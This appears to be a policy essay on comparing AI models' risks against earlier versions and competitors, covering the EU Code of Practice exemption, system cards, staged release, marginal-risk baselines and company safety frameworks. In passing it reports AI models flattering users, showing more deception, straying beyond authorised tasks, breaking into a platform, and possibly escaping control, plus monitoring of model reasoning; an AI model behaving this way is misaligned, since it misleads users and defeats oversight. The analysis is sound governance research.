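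The comparison is made separately for each risk. A model can serve as the reference for a risk if:

1. it was on the market before the Code's publication, or it has completed the full assessment, its developer has found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office has received the report on it;
2. the developer of the new model knows enough about the reference's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards;
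3. there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The Code assumes that developers know enough about their own models to meet the second condition. It makes the same assumption about a competitor's model only if the developer has everything it needs to assess that model fully, including its parameters, the numbers that make up a trained model.

The new model then has to meet three conditions of its own:

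1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm.
2. It scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may ignore minor increases in ability that don't materially raise the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is materially higher.

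The developer must also leave a wide enough safety margin for errors in measurement and gaps in what it knows about the reference.

Under the benchmark condition, a high score counts against the new model, unlike in the pharmacist's test. That makes sense for biological weapons, because a model that knows less can usually help less. It makes less sense for manipulation or loss of human control, because a new version could be no more capable than the old one but more willing to deceive people. The third condition covers such tendencies only if the developer knows about them.

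A model that qualifies is exempt from four duties. Its developer doesn't have to:

- have independent experts evaluate it for that risk before release;
- give outside evaluators free access to it for that risk after release;
- send the AI Office an updated report every six months, if the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified;
- publish a summary of its report.

The developer still has to send the AI Office a report justifying its use of the exemption, and still has to report serious incidents. So the exemption mainly removes checks by outsiders. This is a weakness, because outsiders would be the best people to notice if the developer had compared the two models badly.

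### Can one exemption lead to another?

Suppose model A has completed the full assessment, and model B has skipped the outside evaluation because it is similarly safe to A. The developer wants to compare a new model, C, with B. The Code doesn't explicitly forbid this, but B doesn't qualify as a reference through the assessment route because it hasn't completed the full assessment. Appendix 2 supports this reading by describing the exempted duties as parts of the full process that a developer may later have to complete. The developer therefore has to compare C with A, or finish assessing B first.

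This guards against bio-creep in much the same way as the better rules for updating medical AI.

The other route offers less protection, because a model that was on the market before 10 July 2025 can be a reference without any assessment under the Code. The chapter's chairs, in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, give OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models at the time. Each could be a reference unless there were reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. This loophole matters less as time passes, because a new model can't score materially higher than its reference, and few leading models will be weak enough to qualify.

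If a reference loses its status, for example because researchers discover that it is dangerous, the developer has six months to find another reference for the new model or complete everything it skipped. The six months are better understood as time to redo the assessment than as permission to keep a dangerous model on sale, because a separate part of the Code requires developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary if its risks are unacceptable.

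Companies have started to build the exemption into their procedures. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company won't consider a six-monthly report update necessary for a model that is similarly safe or safer. A sample framework from METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also has a section on such models. The public will find it much harder to learn which models developers have used the exemption for, because the justification goes to the AI Office and the developer doesn't have to publish a summary of the report that contains it.

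### How developers compare versions

AI companies usually publish a *system card*, a document describing a model's tests, when they release a major model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) compares the model mainly with GPT-5.2 Thinking, because there was no GPT-5.3 Thinking. The results on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations, went both ways:

| Test | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
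|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 63.3% | 62.6% |
| HealthBench Hard | 42.0% | 40.1% |
| HealthBench Consensus | 94.5% | 96.6% |

According to OpenAI, GPT-5.4 was more precise than its predecessor when users gave enough background, but worse at asking for background when they didn't. This description is more useful than the scores because a doctor or patient can learn from it what to watch for. The new model was also better at resisting malicious instructions hidden in emails, but slightly worse when the instructions came through another kind of software tool.

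OpenAI used an updated baseline, measuring the older models again instead of using their launch scores. If GPT-5.2 had become less safe since launch, GPT-5.4 could look like an improvement while being less safe than the original GPT-5.2. Readers would want both the launch scores and the new ones to check for this.

OpenAI also ran a more realistic test, in which GPT-5.4 wrote a new final reply to each of a set of recent GPT-5.2 conversations with identifying details removed. Another program then checked the new replies for violations of the company's rules. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's replies would comply with its harassment policy, or about 466 violations per million replies. The test is good at finding large regressions on the questions people really ask. It can't show how a whole conversation with GPT-5.4 would have gone, because GPT-5.2 wrote all the earlier replies.

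In another set of tests, a second AI model tried to detect misbehaviour by reading GPT-5.4's written reasoning. Detection was substantially harder than with GPT-5 in two groups of tests, on memory and misaligned behaviour. OpenAI looked at individual cases and concluded that much of the decline probably came from flaws in the grading. It plans to omit the memory test, and the one test responsible for the decline in the misaligned behaviour group, from future system cards until it has better versions. Fixing bad tests is reasonable, but dropping tests on which a new model did worse makes it harder to see whether the decline continues. It would be better to keep publishing results from the old tests with a warning.

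Anthropic's system cards also compare new models with older ones. The company publishes a report on all its public models every three to six months. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also requires a separate published risk analysis for a new public model if that model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks the company has already analysed in public.

This rule also covers small increases in capability that add up over several unanalysed models. But the policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly", so Anthropic has to judge what the word means.

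The rule for public models also depends only on capability. An update that made a model more deceptive but no more capable wouldn't require a separate analysis, although the next regular report would cover it.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was worse than the one it replaced because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

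*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains what went wrong with the update. It had done well in automated tests and in an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. A few expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users seemed to like it. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The update had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thought had weakened the main signal limiting sycophancy.

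The release decision therefore rested on a relative test that measured the wrong things. People often like flattery, so asking which version they prefer is a poor way to detect it. An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. If one conversation in 1,000 is with someone in a crisis, an update that turned every one of those from good to bad would lower the approval rate by only 0.1 percentage points. A slightly friendlier tone in the other conversations could easily raise it by more.

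The withdrawal was closer to an absolute decision. OpenAI had no numerical limit on sycophancy, but after users complained, it concluded that the model didn't meet its expectations, however well it had scored against its predecessor. OpenAI then promised to block future launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if the A/B tests looked good. This change is sensible because it lets testers stop a release over a problem they can't yet measure well.

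A relative test could have caught the problem too, if OpenAI had compared how often the two versions agreed with users who were wrong.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

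OpenAI seems more likely to have applied an absolute standard, though it may well have used a comparative one too. The stated reason sounds like an absolute test, and it fits OpenAI's governance framework, under which the company doesn't deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. But "more deception" is a comparison, and a company standard could itself require a model to be no more deceptive than its predecessor.

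Holding back GPT-6.1 also did much less harm than refusing a robotaxi that would prevent crashes, because users kept the models they already had and OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

### Staged release and rollback

A developer can limit the damage from a bad update by releasing it to a few people first. The Code of Practice includes this among its examples of safety measures, suggesting that developers can start with vetted users and expand access as they learn how the model behaves.

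Large AI services can learn a lot from a small share of their users. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and a new version makes a dangerous mistake in 1 conversation out of 100,000. If 1% of conversations use the new version for a day, it will make about 10 such mistakes. Giving it to everyone that day would cause about 1,000. But the small release helps only if someone notices the 10 mistakes. A one-day release also can't reveal harm that takes weeks to develop, such as a user becoming dependent on a flattering chatbot.

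If the new version turns out to be bad, the developer can *roll back*, or return the old version to service. OpenAI took about a day to roll back an update to GPT-4o. As long as the developer has kept the old version in working order, restoring it is much easier than rehiring taxi drivers who have found other jobs. But a company that has published a model's parameters can't recall the copies other people have downloaded.

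Rolling back also reverses every improvement. In the pharmacist's case, it would restore the right answers on pairs 5 and 6 but bring back the mistakes on pairs 7, 8 and 9. The pharmacist would be safe only if they still checked the pairs the old version gets wrong. A developer should therefore tell users when it has changed versions, including when it has rolled back.

The biggest problem arises when the old version is unsafe too. Suppose a company's limit is 10 dangerous answers per million conversations. The new version gives 50 and the old one gives 20. Returning to the old version would prevent 30 dangerous answers per million conversations, but would still leave twice as many as the limit allows. A relative test shows only that the old version is safer than the new one.

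Rolling back to the old version may not help if both versions have the same fault. Successive versions often share training data and methods, so a trick that gets one to explain how to make a weapon may work on the other. The old version might be easier to attack, because people have had longer to study it.

The developer can then switch off a dangerous feature, restrict access to vetted users or put stronger filters around the model. For example, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that when Anthropic re-deployed its Fable 5 model worldwide in July 2026, its safeguards included a system that classifies cyber-related prompts and allows, monitors or blocks them. If no such measure brings the risk down to an acceptable level, the developer should take both versions offline. That would be hard on people who depend on the service, so a hospital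 or government office that uses an AI model should know how it would manage without one.

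## Comparing a model's risk with that of other models

When robotaxis replace human drivers, those drivers' crashes stop. But when an AI company releases a new model, its competitors' models usually stay available, so the new model can be as safe as any of them and still increase the total harm. If a chatbot seriously harms 100 people a year with bad medical advice, and an equally safe competitor attracts as many new users, the two will seriously harm 200 people a year.

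Companies therefore often ask how much risk a model adds to a baseline. This is its *marginal risk*:

marginal risk = R_with − R_without

R_with is the total risk in a world that has the new model, and R_without is the total risk in the baseline world. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) consider comparing the two a sensible approach in general. Even if nobody knows how likely a biological attack is, researchers can still measure how much a model helps people with the steps of one.

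### A world without modern AI, or the world as it is

The answer depends heavily on the baseline. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, describe two:

- A **pre-AI baseline** is a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023.
- A **post-AI baseline** includes the riskiest models already available.

Suppose a company asks people with no scientific training to plan a harmless experiment that takes the same skills as making a dangerous virus. With 2023 technology, 5% succeed. With the most helpful model now available, 20% succeed, and with the company's new model, 22%. The new model raises the success rate by 17 percentage points over the pre-AI baseline but only 2 over the post-AI baseline.

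Small additions like this can accumulate. Suppose the yearly chance of a large biological attack was 1% with 2023 technology, and every new model raises it by 0.2 points. Each company treats anything below 0.25 points as minor:

| Releases so far | Yearly risk | Latest release against the post-AI baseline | All releases against the pre-AI baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | +0.2 points | +0.2 points |
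| 5 | 2.0% | +0.2 points | +1.0 point |
| 10 | 3.0% | +0.2 points | +2.0 points |
| 20 | 5.0% | +0.2 points | +4.0 points |

Every release passes the test, but the risk grows fivefold. Alaga and Chen warn of this outcome. It resembles bio-creep, except that no single company has to release many models, since ten companies with two models each would be enough. A company could also get a dangerous model past the test by releasing it in stages.

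A pre-AI baseline shows the rise in risk only if someone counts all the models together. If five companies each compared their own model with the world of 2023, each might find an increase of 0.5 points and call it tolerable, though the five together could add 2.5 points.

The pre-AI baseline can also be too strict. If a free model already gives attackers all the help they could use, blocking a second model with the same abilities protects nobody. The post-AI baseline is better for predicting what one release will change, while the pre-AI baseline is better for judging whether AI as a whole has become too dangerous. Companies should publish both figures. Alaga and Chen found that developers don't consistently specify which baseline they use. They recommend that developers specify it, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes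 unacceptable.

### When a competitor has no safeguards

Suppose company A's model could help someone make a biological weapon, so A filters out dangerous requests. Company B releases an equally capable model without filters. A terrorist whom A turns away can now use B's model, so A's filters seem to achieve little, but they still cost money and sometimes block legitimate biologists. Safeguards can be expensive. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable models adds roughly 20% to the computing they need.

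Williams and colleagues accept that lowering safeguards in this situation seems reasonable at first. But company A would have to establish three things:

1. B's model really has crossed the capability threshold that calls for safeguards.
2. B's safeguards really are weaker.
3. Lowering A's own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the total risk.

Companies have trouble with the first of these even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger safeguards without being certain that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them. Judging B's safeguards is also hard, because B may keep some secret and may get the same protection by a different method.

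Two companies that underestimate each other's safety can both become less safe, even if neither intends to be worse than the other. Suppose companies A and B both stop 90% of dangerous requests, but each believes the other stops only 70%. Each could drop to 80% and still think it was the safer company. If both kept underestimating each other by 20 points, they could then drop to 70% for the same reason.

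### Does the total really stay the same?

Even if A is right about B's model, lowering A's filters leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only under certain conditions. Williams and colleagues name three, and doubt all of them to some degree:

- **Awareness:** attackers know that B's model can help them. Many may only know the more famous model, which could be A's.
- **Low switching costs:** attackers can easily move to B's model. This is less likely if they would have to run it on their own computers.
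- **No complementarities:** having both models is no more useful than having one. In practice, an attacker might use each for the steps it does best.

If 100 people want to misuse a model and only 60 of them know about B's model and can run it, dropping A's filters helps the other 40.

The argument is much weaker for accidents, because harm grows with the number of people who use an unsafe model. Suppose A's chatbot has 50 million conversations a day and gives dangerous health advice in 2 out of every million. B's has 10 million and does so in 10 out of every million. The table shows what A's choices could lead to:

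| What A does | Dangerous answers from A | Dangerous answers from B | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its safeguards, and no users leave | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Keeps them, and 20 million conversations move to B | 60 | 300 | 360 |
| Loosens them to 4 per million, and no users leave | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Copies B | 500 | 100 | 600 |

If A copies B, the harm triples, even though no chatbot is worse than the worst one already available. The table also illustrates the strongest argument for some flexibility, which is that loosening strict safeguards a little could prevent harm if they would otherwise drive many users to B. But lowering A's safeguards to B's level could never reduce the total harm, because everyone would then get dangerous answers at B's rate.

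The risk of losing control of AI systems also adds up across models. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is 1.99%. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped models might make each other more dangerous, for example by exchanging code.

### What the companies' policies allow

In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with a published safety framework referred to competitors' models, openly or by implication. Four of the six did so fairly briefly:

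| Company and date of framework | How other models or tools can matter |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It may lower a model's security level if public models with weaker security have much the same capabilities |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model" |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to existing tools, including models that anyone can download |
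| Amazon, February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools, such as internet search |

Meta's test has the oddest consequences. If two companies each released a model that could guide a terrorist through an attack, neither model would count as critical, because the terrorist could use the other one. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

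In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September, making its position slightly stricter, but it still holds that some safeguards have much less value to society unless the whole industry uses them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most explicit clause. It allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and no comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm this rigorously and conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the adjustment, remain more protective than the other developer, and share information to support that claim.

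These conditions are good, and a company that took the one about overall risk seriously could rarely use the clause for loss-of-control risks. But being "more protective than the other developer" is easy when the other developer has no safeguards. OpenAI also doesn't explain how it would measure a rival's safeguards or what counts as a meaningful increase in risk.

The clause may change, because OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. The announcement came after one of its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and another, Astra, came close to the "critical" threshold for cyberattacks. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing framework, rating Astra as the company's first critical model and requiring stronger safeguards for it.

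The EU's Code of Practice normally requires developers to protect a model's parameters from theft, but it exempts any model that is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download. This makes sense because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model, though it could still go wrong if that model were better at something dangerous, such as designing viruses. The downloadable model doesn't have to be safe, unlike a safe reference model. Williams and colleagues consider it unclear whether developers may make similar comparisons with competitors when they choose safeguards against misuse and accidents.

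### Anthropic's change of course

Anthropic's original policy set an absolute standard. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. From October 2024, the policy also said Anthropic might lower its requirements if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate AI research, every developer make a strong argument that not even a group backed by a major state could use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, close monitoring of its own AI development and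 regular reports. It says it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally".

In exchange, Anthropic has to be more open about the total risk. It must estimate the absolute risk that remains for each threat, and admit when a model poses a significant risk even if other companies' models make its own contribution look small. If it finds that the industry-wide risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also explain:

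- how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors';
- what part the comparison played in its assessment;
- what benefits it expects from continuing;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve these reports. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must also approve them.

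This makes it harder to make a dangerous decision look safe by choosing a favourable baseline. But the board and the trust may approve any level of risk, and the procedure does not require Anthropic to stay safer than its competitors.

A separate set of commitments depends on what competitors do. Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it crosses the threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
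|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models can argue strongly that theirs are safe | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

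The table has no row for a competitor that is close behind and careless, or for one whose safeguards Anthropic can't judge. That may well be the most common situation, and it is where a promise to wait would hurt Anthropic most. The company does say it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic says it has met the threshold for automating research. Anthropic based this on "what we expect from future models" and its rate of progress, not on its current models. Whether these commitments now require Anthropic to delay depends partly on how soon it expects those models and how sure it is about its competitors.

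Later that month, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026). A company can evidently hold models back without waiting for an industry-wide agreement, although it gives up much less by pausing releases than by pausing development. The policy itself hadn't changed by 2 December, when Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, from July, as the newest.

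### Small shares of a very large risk

Some critics think companies should never use marginal risk to justify dangerous models. A laboratory with a 1% chance of leaking a deadly virus doesn't become acceptable just because another laboratory is equally careless. Williams and colleagues make a similar comparison with aviation, where no regulator would let an airline cut its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

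There are also only a few leading AI companies. If five of them contributed equally to a 40% risk of catastrophe and their risks simply added up, each would still be adding 8 percentage points, which is far too much.

The critics' argument is even stronger when the risks don't add up. Suppose several companies each have an independent 50% chance of building an AI system so powerful that the first one decides what happens to everyone. Whoever builds it, there is a 40% chance that it causes a catastrophe. With n companies, the total risk is

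0.4 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ)

| Companies | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20 points |
| 2 | 30% | 10 points |
| 3 | 35% | 5 points |
| 4 | 37.5% | 2.5 points |
| 5 | 38.75% | 1.25 points |

If there are five companies, each can truthfully say that dropping out alone would lower the risk by only 1.25 points. Those five reductions add up to 6.25 points, but if all five companies stopped, the risk would fall by 38.75 points. Marginal risk leaves out most of the danger here because each company assumes the others will continue.

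Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who develops a fatal cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every operator liable. Courts might treat AI companies the same way, especially if the companies had recognised a risk, introduced safeguards and then weakened them because a competitor had none.

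### Could taking part make everyone safer?

The best defence of a careful company is that its marginal risk is negative. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that Anthropic, which Amodei runs, can make AI less dangerous overall than if the company didn't exist. Other companies can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and they have to compete with it for staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and finds that those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

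In the example above, four companies that will continue regardless create a risk of 37.5%. Suppose a fifth joins them and its safety research cuts the chance that a powerful system causes a catastrophe, whoever builds it, from 40% to 35%. The total risk then falls to about 33.9%. Even a cut to 38% would make joining worthwhile. But if the extra competition makes everyone hurry and raises that chance to 45%, the total rises to 43.6%. Amodei acknowledges that a leading company has more influence on safety but also speeds up the field. Outsiders can't easily tell which effect is larger, and a company that earns billions from taking part is poorly placed to judge.

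Anthropic makes a related argument about collective action in its policy. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this hasn't happened yet. This is a serious argument against promising to pause regardless of what others do, but a much weaker one for lowering safeguards, because a company can usually filter requests about biological weapons and still compete. Anthropic itself promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against such weapons, and doesn't make that promise conditional on what its competitors do.

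Critics would prefer that companies agree to stop. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But an agreement could help even if someone didn't join. In the example, the risk with six companies would be about 39.4%. If five stopped, it would be 20%, provided the remaining company was no more reckless than the rest.

Amodei does want the industry to slow down, and proposes laws that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls for pacing AI development through government intervention and collective action by companies. A government could limit the total risk from all models, which no company can do alone. In the earlier example, if it capped the yearly chance of a biological attack at 3%, the tenth release would be the last until a company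 improved its safeguards. The government would also need a fair way to choose who makes those ten releases, because giving them to whoever came first would reward the companies that hurried most.
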